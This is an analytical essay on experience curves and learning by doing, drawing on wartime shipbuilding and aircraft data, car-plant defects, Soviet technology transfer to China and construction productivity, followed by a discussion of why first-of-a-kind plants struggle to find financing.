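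Calship's workers also built the first ships before the yard was finished. Many cranes and workshops were not ready, so they had to assemble more of each ship on the ways. Thompson therefore attributed the whole 45 percent fall in hours over the first 20 ships to the unfinished yard, and the rest of the reduction mainly to investment. On average, only about 5 percent of the reduction in hours remained unexplained, which Thompson said left "no room for learning by doing".

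That conclusion depends on two debatable steps. First, the initial 20 ships account for 4.3 of the yard's 8.4 doublings of cumulative output, so Thompson assigned just over half of the experience curve to the unfinished yard before estimating anything, though any learning should be fastest there. Second, Thompson used cumulative output to help estimate how much capital the yard really had in use. This is valid only if cumulative output has no direct effect on labour hours, which is the point in dispute. The resulting estimate that each 1 percent increase in equipment cut labour hours by 1.6 percent looks high.

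Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, reports that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to new data on capital, and that part of the productivity gain came from a decline in quality. The Liberty ships are therefore weak evidence for any particular learning rate, but these findings do not show that shipbuilders learned nothing.

### Wartime production as a natural experiment

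War production makes it easier to separate the effects of experience from those of time than ordinary markets do, because the armed forces mainly bought what they needed to fight. In 1943 an official review of American military purchasing stated that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not rise steadily over time. Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car continued to fall after output dropped.

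Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used three sets of American data. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or production sites, mostly aircraft, with some ships and motor vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. The third consists of monthly price indices for contracts from the War Department's branches. They related the change in cost to the change in cumulative production, and added a constant monthly improvement to represent all progress not tied to the product's own output.

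| Data | Learning rate after allowing for the time trend | Share of cost fall linked to experience | Share linked to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 46% | 54% |

A conventional experience curve fitted to the labour data, without a time trend, gave a learning rate of 20 percent, the same as Wright's. The 14 percent rate is lower because it comes from a model that includes the trend and uses month-to-month changes. Unit costs matter more than labour hours to a company waiting to reach a mass market. They fell more slowly, possibly because better equipment saved labour but added to other costs, and possibly because the labour data come mainly from the fast-improving aircraft industry.

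The study by Lafond and colleagues supports the view that production affected costs, but in two of its three data sets the time trend explained more than half of the fall. Our World in Data gives experience all the credit, describing the study as showing that it was "cumulative experience that drove a decline in prices". It also reports that the price decline slowed after the war, which the study cannot show because its cost data end in 1945. What's New Under the Sun gives the shares correctly but describes the part linked to experience as learning by doing. Lafond and colleagues could not observe research spending for each product, and they treat experience as a stand-in for anything that grew with a product's output, including research and investment. The table's shares for experience are therefore better read as upper limits on learning by doing.

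If a product has an apparent learning rate of 20 percent and its output doubles every two years, its cost halves in about six years. A subsidy that made output double every year would shorten that wait to about three years if production caused the whole decline, and to just over four if it caused half. If production caused none of the decline, the wait would still be six years. The time trend, the part of the decline that production didn't cause, reflects improvements elsewhere, such as better machine tools or cheaper materials. More research in those fields might speed it up, but buying more of the product would not.

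The estimates are uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many units of most products factories had made before the war. Other reasonable guesses could raise the time trend's share to about 70 percent. Allowing each branch of the War Department its own time trend made the effect of experience on contract prices disappear, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate. Many contracts repaid the supplier's actual costs, which gave factories little direct reason to economise. Most factories were also making fixed designs in large numbers, whereas a new technology often goes through many designs before reaching the mass market. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, reaches the same overall conclusion and attributes similar shares of the progress to production experience and to outside improvements.

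### Learning when a factory is short of capacity

Military need determined how many aircraft the United States ordered, but officials could still choose which factories built them. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024), which uses monthly reports from American aircraft plants, finds that the military tended to send orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly. In ordinary experience-curve regressions, productivity was already rising before output increased, which suggests that some of the apparent learning was reverse causality. The same problem could affect the labour data of Lafond and colleagues, since 124 of their 152 series come from aircraft production.

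Ilzetzki's solution was to estimate how much demand for each production line had risen for strategic reasons, using the output of all other plants making the same class of aircraft. If commanders decided they needed more bombers and fewer fighters, the change had little to do with how well any particular bomber plant was performing. The 2023 draft of *Learning by Necessity* reports that a 1 percent rise in demand increased productivity in the average plant by about a third of a percent. The paper measures productivity in physical aircraft and adjusts for plants running their machines longer.

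The gains were concentrated in plants that were already short of capacity. Ilzetzki judged how short a plant was from how many shifts it ran, how long its employees worked, and whether local wages were high or workers scarce. Plants that had been using their capacity more heavily at the start of the war gained 60 to 100 percent more productivity in the year after the same rise in demand. They were more likely to replace custom, nearly handmade production with standard parts on a production line. They also sent more work to subcontractors and did more to reduce absenteeism. A plant with idle machines could fill a larger order by using them, so its managers had less reason to change their methods.

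This matters for a first commercial plant, which often has spare capacity while its owners look for customers. The wartime results suggest that extra sales would initially lower such a plant's costs less than an experience curve predicts. But its managers would have a much newer process to improve than aircraft makers did, and none of the wartime plants had to find a buyer.

Evidence is mixed on whether gains last when output falls. Kazuhiro Mishina examined Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle and found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed. Lafond and colleagues found that this pattern did not hold across their data, as the M-20 illustrates. How well factories retain and pass on what they have learned depends partly on whether they keep it in people or in written procedures.

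### Curves for parts of a product

A single experience curve for a whole plant can hide large differences between its parts. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, study electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They divide the capital cost into the stack (where the splitting happens), the balance of plant (such as compressors and tanks), and engineering, procurement and construction. Factories mass-produce stacks, and they assume that stack costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling, with 15 and 25 percent as alternatives. The other two make up most of the cost, and experience with solar power suggests that their costs fall more slowly.

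Suppose that stacks account for 40 percent of a project's cost and that their cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative installations, while all other costs fall by 5 percent. After 3.1 doublings the stacks cost half as much, but the whole project costs only 29 percent less. Halving the project's cost takes about seven doublings. If installations double every two years, that is about 14 years, compared with about six for the stacks alone. The project's learning rate also declines, from 11 percent for the first doubling to 8 percent for the seventh, because the stacks become a smaller share of the total cost. An analyst who fits one curve to early projects would therefore forecast too early a date for reaching a given cost.

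An experience curve also depends on whose production is counted. The two kinds of stack in commercial use are alkaline stacks, which use a liquid and relatively cheap metals such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks, which need platinum and iridium and a different production process. A shared curve assumes that building either kind lowers the cost of both, so it would predict cheaper PEM stacks even if customers bought only alkaline ones. Trade barriers could also separate learning by region. Chinese alkaline stacks are already much cheaper than Western ones, and if manufacturers stop sharing equipment, staff and licences, Chinese sales may do little to lower Western costs. Atouife and Jenkins therefore consider up to four separate curves, one for each kind of stack in each region.

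Construction and permitting costs depend even more on location. German subsidies for solar panels lowered panel prices for everyone because the factories sold worldwide, but installing panels on American roofs still costs much more than in Germany or Australia. If learning about construction is local, a country that builds its first electrolysis plant after the rest of the world has built a hundred would get stacks at the price of the hundredth plant but still pay first-plant construction costs. International engineering firms can bring some of this knowledge with them, and modular plants that arrive nearly complete leave less to learn on site. Atouife and Jenkins find arguments on both sides and recommend testing several learning structures, since plausible choices lead to widely different projected costs.

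All of these curves depend on how much companies build, which is very uncertain for electrolysers. By 2024, companies had announced projects totalling 520 gigawatts, but investors had made a final decision to fund only 20 gigawatts.

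## Production know-how: where it is held and how fast it spreads

A company that builds the second plant of its kind can start where the first left off only if the know-how reaches the new plant. Engineers can write some of it down and send it. The rest may lie in workers' skills, a shift's routines or the settings of a particular machine, and staff at the new plant may have to work it out again.

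### What people learn when a factory improves

Many production gains come from finding small faults. Brian Potter, who writes about construction, describes two from a circuit-board maker in *Where are my damn learning curves?* In one, the parts were not the colour an equipment manufacturer had assumed, which interfered with a camera-based sensor. In the other, a thin layer of adhesive disrupted the machine that placed the parts. Engineers who have found such a fault can warn another factory about it in a sentence.

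Tacit knowledge is a skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as walking. People learn it by practising, usually beside somebody who already has it. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on the work of the physicist César Hidalgo, gives the example of Moses Brown, who had a copy of a British spinning machine in New England. Nobody there could run it properly until Samuel Slater, who had worked such machines in Britain, came and fixed it.

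*Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes a wrench factory to which the definition is harder to apply. Workers there forged hot metal in a die, which grew larger with wear until the wrenches came out too big. One evening the sizes began to vary erratically. An investigator found that a new man was tinkering with the furnace temperature, and that the steel could stand much more heat than the instructions allowed. Hotter wrenches shrink more as they cool, so the factory began making its dies slightly small and raising the temperature as the dies wore. Each die then lasted three times as long.

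The factory learned this from production, but the knowledge was not tacit. Nobody there had it before the investigation, and afterwards a written instruction was enough to pass it on. If many of the gains on an experience curve are like this, a second factory could have them on its first day.

Some processes work for reasons that nobody knows. Fogbank is a secret material used in American nuclear warheads. The US government decided in the early 1990s to stop making it and dismantle the plant, and in 2000 to start again. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that an official Los Alamos journal later said the responsible agency had lost nearly all its knowledge of how to make it. In an answer reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency denies having lost the recipe but accepts that many experienced staff had retired. According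 to Historic Mysteries, a popular website and a weak source for a secret programme, modern cleaning methods had removed an impurity that the material needed and that the original makers had not known about. If that is right, a recipe containing everything the makers knew could still have failed. The potassium from Coolidge's clay crucibles was a similar hidden ingredient.

### Where a car plant kept its knowledge

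The car plant whose defects fell along Wright's law offers better evidence of where know-how is held. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses the plant's records of nearly 200,000 cars. Its software logged several hundred operations on each car, including how hard a wrench had turned a bolt, and flagged defects. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in the first eight weeks of production, then more slowly to about 10. Separate inspections of finished cars found a similar improvement, so workers were not simply reporting fewer faults.

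Managers then changed the workers and the product at different times, which makes it possible to compare the two.

| Change | What stayed the same | Defects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New second shift, seven weeks after the first | Product and machines | Below the first shift's from the start, by 5 to 10 percent on average |
| Second model, 17 weeks after the first | Workers and assembly line | High at first; level with the first model after four weeks |
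| Third model, 13 weeks later | Workers and assembly line | Still about 16 per car at the end of the year, against 8 for the other two |

New workers making a familiar car did well at once, while experienced workers making a new car did badly. If the know-how had been held by the first shift's workers, the opposite should have happened. The same workstations also tended to produce the most defects on both shifts, although different people worked at them. Levitt and colleagues concluded that much of the knowledge lay in the equipment and the plant's organisation, for example in adjusted tools and redesigned workstations. *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) had earlier found a similar transfer between shifts.

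The second shift may have picked up some skill during the week it spent watching the first. But it would have had to learn several months' worth of skill in that week, and even a perfect handover would only have brought it level with the first shift, and it did better. Better parts from suppliers are another possible explanation, since both shifts would have benefited from them.

Levitt and colleagues also found that cutting absences to the level of the plant's better periods would have reduced defects by only about 1 percent, which suggests that individual workers mattered little. This is weaker than the evidence from the second shift, because the plant had organised its workers into teams that rotated through related tasks, so teammates could do an absent worker's job.

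### Whether factories forget

Know-how should survive a pause in production better if it is held in equipment and routines than if it is held in people. Early studies still found heavy losses. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that Liberty shipyards lost 15 to 25 percent of their accumulated experience each month, while Peter Thompson later estimated 3 to 6 percent.

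These rates describe the loss of experience, not of productivity. On an experience curve with a 20 percent learning rate, a plant that loses half its experience moves back one doubling, so its unit cost rises by 25 percent. The table applies this to a plant that stops production for a year.

| Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year | Unit cost on restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 3.0 times as high |
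| 15% | 14% | 1.9 times |
| 6% | 48% | 1.27 times |
| 3% | 69% | 1.12 times |

At the early rates of forgetting, a first-of-a-kind plant that stood idle for a year while its owners looked for customers would lose most of what its staff had learned. At the later rates, it would lose roughly a third to a half, which would raise its unit cost by 12 to 27 percent. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used National Archives records, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and concluded that the rate of forgetting may well be zero.

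Aircraft data have led to a similar dispute. An influential study had attributed rising costs at Lockheed to forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a simpler explanation proposed by three economists, two of whom had analysed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. Parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes accounted for most of the increase at McDonnell Douglas. When workers went on strike there and at Lockheed, managers kept the lines running, and costs rose slightly before returning to their usual level. The case is less complete for Lockheed, because the economists had no data on its parts shortages and used a substitute.

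Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant they studied lost 3 to 7 percent of its experience a week, or roughly 14 to 28 percent a month, which is as high as the early estimates for ships. But allowing for forgetting barely improved their equation's fit to the data, and the plant never stopped for long enough to test forgetting properly. Forgetting may be a bigger problem where the work depends more on personal skill. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) found it among ambulance companies and attributed at least part of it to the decay of workers' skills.

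### Sending machines without the people who understand them

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build 156 large industrial projects, worth 45.7 percent of China's 1949 GDP. Each was supposed to receive Soviet machinery and blueprints, and Soviet experts who would stay an average of three years to train engineers, supervisors and technicians. The work ran late, and when the two governments fell out in 1960, the aid stopped abruptly. Some steel plants had received machines and training, some only machines and some neither. Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed the three groups for four decades in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*. The plants had been similar before the aid arrived, and the government did not systematically favour one group with materials or easier quotas.

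Plants that received only machines did better than those that received nothing for the first six years. Their advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also received training were about 20 percent ahead of the machine-only plants after 20 years and about 50 percent ahead after 40. In the 1960s and 1970s, only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced their obsolete Soviet equipment with modern machinery.

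The Chinese result may differ from that of the car plant, where knowledge appeared to be held in the equipment and organisation, because the studies covered different stages of production. Levitt and colleagues observed one year of a process that the company's engineers had just installed, while Giorcelli and Li observed what happened after the experts had left and the machines had aged. A new crew can run a well-adjusted line within days, but changing or replacing the line takes people who understand why it works. The Chinese result does not isolate tacit knowledge, though, because Soviet experts also taught mathematics, physics and chemistry, which the engineers could in principle have learned from books.

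The results suggest that a second producer can enter the market quickly by buying equipment, but that further cost reductions depend on training that takes years.

### Why some products improve faster than others

One explanation for differing learning rates is that in some designs every change disturbs many other parts. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified Auerswald's factory model enough to solve it with algebra. In their version, each change to a product affects the cost of a cluster of *d* components, including the one engineers set out to change. In each trial, engineers pick a component at random, try new versions of the whole cluster and keep them only if the cluster's total cost falls.

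Suppose that earlier improvements have cut every component to a tenth of its highest possible cost, and that a new version is equally likely to cost anything from zero to that maximum. If the component affects nothing else, one trial in ten succeeds. If each change affects two components, the sum of two random costs has to be lower than before, and only one trial in 50 succeeds. With three components it is about one in 220. In the long run, cost falls in proportion to

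(number of trials)^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. In this example γ is 1.

| Components affected by each change (*d*) | Fall in cost per doubling of trials | Increase in trials needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 6 | 11% | 64-fold |

The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate. A product with thousands of nearly independent parts can improve faster than one with 20 parts that all constrain one another. In real designs, some components are more interconnected than others, and the slowest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. Total cost may then stay flat for a long time and fall suddenly when somebody improves that component. The formula matches McNerney and colleagues' simulations but is harder to apply to a real product, because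 the value of *d* depends on how finely engineers divide the design into parts.

Production know-how also depends on repetition, which product changes interrupt. Egelman, Epple and colleagues studied ten years of weekly data from a single plant. Knowledge passed from older to newer generations of the plant's main product, but they found no significant transfer to the plant's other products. Extensive customization for individual buyers also lowered productivity. In one of Potter's examples, a clothing company's costs followed a normal learning curve for about 400,000 garments, but the curve started again when the company added a second style.

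Small units allow more repetition for the same total output. A gigawatt of solar capacity takes 2.5 million 400-watt panels, which gives manufacturers about 21 doublings of experience, while a single large reactor can provide the same capacity. But doubling the inputs to a power plant more than doubles its output, so developers of large plants may accept slower learning in return for a lower cost per kilowatt.

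### Construction, where costs rarely fall

*Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) cites an estimate that output per hour in American construction grew by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing. Builders needed about 85 hours of labour for 100 square feet of housing in 1962 and need about 86.5 now. This comparison slightly understates builders' progress, since modern houses have more bathrooms, use less energy and must withstand stronger winds. One study of 200 building tasks found that productivity rose on average between 1976 and 1998. But Potter found no average improvement in a separate sample of 40 tasks, and most other measures are flat or falling.

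Part of the explanation is that housebuilding is old. Americans had about 45 million homes in 1950 and have built more than 100 million since, so the cumulative total has doubled less than twice. Even a learning rate of 10 percent would have cut costs by only about 16 percent in that time. Building costs instead rose at least as fast as other prices.

Builders learn within a project. A 1965 United Nations report collected studies from a dozen countries and found that crews usually worked faster on later floors and on later copies of a building. They slowed slightly when they started each new building in a series. On one concrete building, a week's closure for Easter noticeably slowed the crew. That loss was far quicker than any estimate of forgetting in shipyards, so the crew had probably lost its rhythm rather than its knowledge.

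At the car plant, changing the product did much more harm than changing the workers. Housebuilders often change the crew, the design and the site all at once. Soil, slope and climate differ between sites, and some 20,000 local permitting authorities have differing rules. Subcontractors work from sparse drawings and fill in the rest from tacit knowledge, so a builder trying a new method has to pay for extra design and training and risks going far over budget.

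Moving construction into factories has not solved the problem. A factory can economically deliver large building sections only within about a day's drive, which limits its market. The sections also need extra structure to survive the trip and extra connectors to join them on site. Mobile homes are cheaper to build. *Where are my damn learning curves?* attributes much of the saving to a stable process that workers can keep improving, since the methods are often fairly manual.

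### Whether know-how needs time or only trials

Levitt and colleagues found that defects at the car plant fell as workers built more cars, and that the passage of time did not reduce defects once the number of cars was taken into account. A plant that builds cars faster should therefore get rid of its defects sooner, as long as its staff can keep up. But the first shift's defects rose by roughly 15 percent while the second shift was starting, and the launch of the third model raised the first model's defects by almost 30 percent. Levitt and colleagues suspect that staff who had been solving old problems moved to the new ones. If so, doubling output might reveal faults faster than staff could fix them.

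Parallel trials help most when the parts of a design are independent. In McNerney and colleagues' model, ten teams working on separate components can each keep their best result and combine them at the end. If two teams change clusters that share a component, they may produce different versions of it, and the company can use only one. The other team has to start again from the new design. Highly connected products therefore need more trials and more successive rounds of trials.

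Simulated trials avoid the cost of production, but a simulation contains only what its builders know or assume. An accurate model of heat and shrinkage could have revealed the better forging method without a new employee's tinkering, if its builders had not taken the written temperature limit as fact. A simulation of the circuit-board line would probably have shown the parts in the wrong colour, because the manufacturer of the real equipment had made the same mistake. No one could have simulated the effect of an impurity they did not know was there.

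Some faults also take time to show, however many trials run at once. The car plant's software could flag a badly tightened bolt while the car was still on the line, but the cracks in Liberty ships appeared only after launch. By then workers had built many more ships the same way, and extra yards would only have added to the number.

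## The valley of death: paying for the first plant of its kind

The valley of death is the stage at which a technology is too costly for research grants or venture capital and too risky for banks. It usually falls between the pilot line and the first full-size plant. The developer knows that the process works on a small scale but may need several hundred million dollars to find out whether it works on a large one, and the project stops if nobody provides the money.

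The valley of death adds to commercialization delay only when investors turn down a plant that would have been worth building. They also turn down many bad projects, which does no harm.

### Why a worthwhile plant may find no backer

The first builder pays for lessons that later builders use. Suppose each plant of a new kind earns $1 billion over its life after running costs. The first one costs $1.25 billion to build, and the learning rate is 10 percent.

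| Plant | Cost ($ million) | Profit or loss ($ million) | Total for all plants so far ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,250 | −250 | −250 |
| 2nd | 1,125 | −125 | −375 |
| 4th | 1,013 | −13 | −445 |
| 5th | 979 | +21 | −424 |
| 10th | 881 | +119 | +7 |
| 20th | 793 | +207 | +1,740 |

Twenty plants together make a profit of $1.7 billion, but the first one loses $250 million. The first four lose $445 million in total, and the next sixteen earn nearly $2.2 billion. A company that built the first four could try to recover its losses on the later plants, but its rivals could build those too, because they could hire its engineers and buy from its suppliers. If ten companies, including the pioneer, share the sixteen plants equally, each earns about $219 million, and the pioneer has still lost $227 million overall. It would need to build more than a fifth of the later plants to break even,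 and a larger share once it had paid interest on the early losses. Every company therefore does best by waiting for another to go first.

Developers of fusion power expect such a gap. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) cites industry and investor reports that put the cost of electricity at $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour from the first commercial plants, and at $60 to $100 from later ones after much learning. The estimate for later plants comes from people who hope to sell them. If customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour, a first plant of 400 megawatts that runs 80 percent of the time would lose between $140 million and $280 million a year.

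Investors also find it hard to judge the risk, because developers know more about their process and have good reason to sound confident. According to *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), investors find new energy technologies extremely difficult to check, and young companies often own nothing they could pledge against a loan. Investors who cannot tell good projects from bad ones will offer terms that suit the average project, which may be too harsh for the best ones.

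A first plant costs too much for most venture capital funds, which invest in young companies in exchange for shares. Their late investments run from about $10 million to $100 million, and a first plant can easily cost several times that. A typical fund lasts ten years and spreads its money over ten to twenty companies, hoping that one or two will pay for all the rest. It usually wants to sell its shares within three to five years of a large investment.

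A bank that lends money for the plant gets back at most the loan plus interest, however well the plant does. Suppose a bank makes a one-year loan to a plant with a one-in-five chance of failing, and would recover half of what it lent if the plant failed. To earn 5 percent on average, the bank has to charge about 19 percent interest. Interest at that rate makes failure more likely, so many banks prefer to wait until the design has an operating record, which requires someone to build and run a first plant.

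### What happened at 44 pioneer plants

In the 1970s the US government hoped to replace imported oil with liquid fuel made from coal and shale, but the estimated cost of the plants kept rising. The Department of Energy (DOE) paid the research organisation RAND to find out why. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) draws on confidential records of 44 plants from 34 companies, including Exxon, Dow and DuPont. The plants, all in the United States or Canada, made chemicals and refinery products or processed minerals. They cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars, or nearly $700 million today. The companies chose which plants to include, but RAND asked them to pick mainly plants with some new technology and not to pick any solely because it had gone badly.

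| When the company estimated the cost | Error that companies usually expected | Average estimate as a share of final cost |
|---|---|---|
| During research and development | ±40% | 49% |
| After choosing the basic layout and equipment | ±20% | 78% |
| After at least 30% of the detailed design | ±10% | 83% |
| With the design nearly complete | ±5% | 93% |

These figures exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to change the plant's size or products. Before those corrections, all the outside causes together explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. Merrow and colleagues had expected regulatory changes to have a large effect in the 1970s, but found that companies had foreseen most of the cost. The analysis also excludes cases in which managers rejected an estimate as too high and received a lower one, which was usually less accurate.

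The best predictors of an estimate that was too low were the share of the plant's cost that went into commercially unproven technology, trouble with impurities during development, the number of linked process steps, and how little the company had settled about the site and the design. An equation with these four features and a measure of how many items the estimate covered explained 83 percent of the variation in how far estimates fell short of actual costs.

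For a six-step plant whose owner estimates the cost early in the design, with moderate knowledge of the site, the equation predicts that the estimate will cover about 85 percent of the final cost if the plant uses only proven technology and has had no trouble with impurities. The predicted share falls to about 50 percent if half the plant's cost is in unproven technology, the process is still under development and impurities have caused moderate trouble. A financier who compares estimates for two such plants will therefore think the new technology much cheaper than it is. The equation was fitted to a particular set of plants and would be less accurate for others.

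Many plants also produced less than their owners had planned. Companies usually assume that a plant will run at 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity. Between the seventh and twelfth months after start-up, the plants averaged 72 percent. Of the 43 with usable records, 22 were below 85 percent, and nearly a quarter were at half capacity or less. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 percent and the rest 66 percent. Each new step lowered a plant's output by about ten percentage points of capacity, whatever the step cost.

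Plants that handled mainly solids averaged 49 percent of their design capacity, compared with 84 percent for those that handled liquids and gases. Output was also lower where engineers had calculated the flows of heat and material from theory because no earlier plant had measured them, and where waste had been a problem during development. Merrow and colleagues found no link between building a smaller trial plant and the accuracy of the cost estimates or the later output, although their data on this were incomplete.

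Low output is expensive because the owner has already paid for the whole plant. Merrow and colleagues calculated that the owner of a hypothetical shale-oil plant running at 85 percent of capacity could earn a 15 percent return by selling oil at less than $40 a barrel. At 50 percent of capacity, the price would have to be more than $60. If the plant ran at 30 percent for three years and then at 90 percent for seventeen, the price would still have to be more than $50.

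Chemical and oil companies commonly demanded an after-tax return of 25 to 40 percent before they would approve a plant with unproven technology. Suppose a company expects $30 million a year from a plant it thinks will cost $100 million, a return of 30 percent. If that estimate covers only 78 percent of the final cost, the plant costs $128 million. If the plant also runs at 72 percent of capacity instead of 90, the income falls to $24 million at best, and the return is at most 19 percent. Much of the demand for a 30 percent return therefore corrects for estimates that are too optimistic.

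### Tests of whether money is the constraint

The best evidence that a lack of money holds back good projects comes from small research grants. The DOE awards these to small companies through competitions under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Each competition has on average 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many awards there will be, so the lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are likely to be much alike, and any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Howell made this comparison for competitions held between 1995 and 2013, which drew more than 4,500 companies.

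*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) reports that a first grant of up to $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later receiving venture capital, and that the effect was stronger for companies short of cash. The 2019 analysis found that the grant also raised revenue by about 15 percent and employment by about 19 percent. A small grant should not have made so much difference if investors had been turning these companies down because their ideas were bad. The grant pays for what Howell, quoted by the American think tank ITIF (2017), calls "proof-of-concept work that reduces investor uncertainty about the technology". Howell thinks the effect probably does not come from investors taking the award as a sign of quality.

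Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which had no detectable effect on revenue, wages or employment. The mix of applicants may be one reason. According to Howell's summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40 percent of first-stage winners did not apply, and these were disproportionately companies that had already found venture capital.

A first plant costs thousands of times more than the grants that worked, so Howell's results apply only to the start of the valley of death. Venture funding is also weak evidence that a project was good, because the years Howell studied include a boom in which venture investors lost heavily on clean energy.

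*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) found that venture funds put more than $25 billion into clean energy companies between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. More than 90 percent of the companies that first raised money after 2007 failed to return the original investment.

| Kind of company | Returned to first-round investors per dollar |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about 17 cents |
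| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |
| Software | about $3.50 |
| Financing and building projects with proven technology | 25 cents |
| Other, such as energy audits and recycling | 20 cents |

Gaddy and colleagues conclude that venture capital is the wrong kind of money for new energy hardware. The start-ups took too long to develop for a fund's timetable, needed factories before their technology was ready, and sold commodity products at thin margins. Large energy companies seldom wanted to buy these start-ups. Medical start-ups also need a lot of money and time, but drug companies will buy one that has passed some of its trials, so its investors can sell before the expensive later stages.

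The table only partly supports this explanation. Companies that combined existing hardware lost more per dollar invested than those with new science, and companies that built solar farms with proven equipment did badly too. All of them faced the financial crisis of 2008, falling natural gas prices and cheap Chinese solar panels. The data also have gaps, because most companies did not disclose their first round of funding. Gaddy and colleagues counted a company as worthless if it had raised no money for three years. They measured what happened to impatient investors, and nobody knows whether patient ones would have done better.

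The broadest evidence on full-size plants is a collection of 511 demonstration projects, which are large plants that developers build partly to prove a technology. They cover nine fields, including nuclear power, wind, steel, cement and synthetic fuels. Third Way, a think tank that favours such spending, reports that the review behind the collection found that public money was often essential for crossing the valley of death, and gives nuclear and solar power as examples. The collection cannot show what would have happened to the same projects without public money.

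Nemet (2023), in *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations*, concludes that developers need a series of increasingly large demonstrations and a market that survives a fall in prices. A follow-up study of carbon capture found that a plant designed to capture an extra million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year had a nearly 50 percent higher risk of its owners stopping it or putting it on hold. Nemet found no significant change in the share of the cost that private companies paid, though one would expect that share to grow if successive projects made a technology safer for investors.

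Demonstrations may work better for small, familiar products. *Do Pilot and Demonstration Projects Work?* (Blackburn, Flowers and colleagues, 2018) compared places, technologies and years with and without such projects, and found that the projects raised the adoption of green building methods by 12 percent in the markets they affected.

### The case that investors are right

Another explanation is that investors mostly refuse plants that deserve refusal. If so, a technology without a backer is usually a failure rather than a late success, and paying for its first plant would only increase the loss. The RAND figures fit this explanation, since a banker who doubted the early estimates for a new process in the 1970s was usually right. So do the solar companies that Gaddy and colleagues describe, such as Solyndra, which tried to replace silicon with a thin film of other materials. These companies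 could not match the falling price of conventional silicon panels. The world would have had solar power just as soon if investors had refused to pay for their factories.

Governments may also choose worse than investors do. Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argued in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991) that politics makes government projects "susceptible to performance underruns and cost overruns". Politicians keep a plant going after it has failed because it brings jobs to their districts. Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to finance the kind of plants that RAND was studying, and closed it six years later, after oil prices had fallen. At a debate reported by ITIF, Thernstrom asked whether the corporation had been a terrible pork barrel or had advanced important science.

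Later programmes did somewhat better. Hart (2018), in *Beyond the Technology Pork Barrel*, assessed 53 energy demonstrations that the Obama administration began between 2009 and 2011. According to ITIF's *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap Between Clean Energy R&D* (2017), which summarises the work, that decade suggests that officials can end failed projects, although the administration's record of avoiding premature scale-up of unproven technologies was uneven.

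Private losses cannot settle the argument, because both readings predict them. In the example of the twenty plants, an investor is right to refuse to build the first, yet society still loses $1.7 billion. The answer depends on whether the later plants would have made money, which nobody can observe for a technology that stopped after one plant. The lessons of research do spread widely. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, published in the *American Economic Review*, estimates that for every patent produced by small companies with DOE grants, others who benefit from the work produce three more. But patents record research, and what builders learn about pipes and contractors may spread less far.

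Howell's comparison shows fairly convincingly that a lack of money held back young companies that needed to prove a concept. There is no equally good test for full-size plants, where a lack of finance probably delays some technologies and rightly ends others. Histories of commercialization delay overstate the role of finance because they cover products that eventually succeeded, so every refusal to fund them turned out to be a mistake.

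### Ways of paying for the first plant

A government can take on part of the risk by guaranteeing a loan, which means promising to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. This lowers the interest rate. A company that borrows $1 billion for 20 years pays about $134 million a year at 12 percent and $80 million at 5 percent. If one plant in five fails and the government recovers half of each lost loan, the guarantee costs taxpayers an average of $100 million per $1 billion lent. Guarantees leave the lender with little reason to check the project, so officials have to do it. Solyndra had about $500 million in federal loan guarantees when it went bankrupt.

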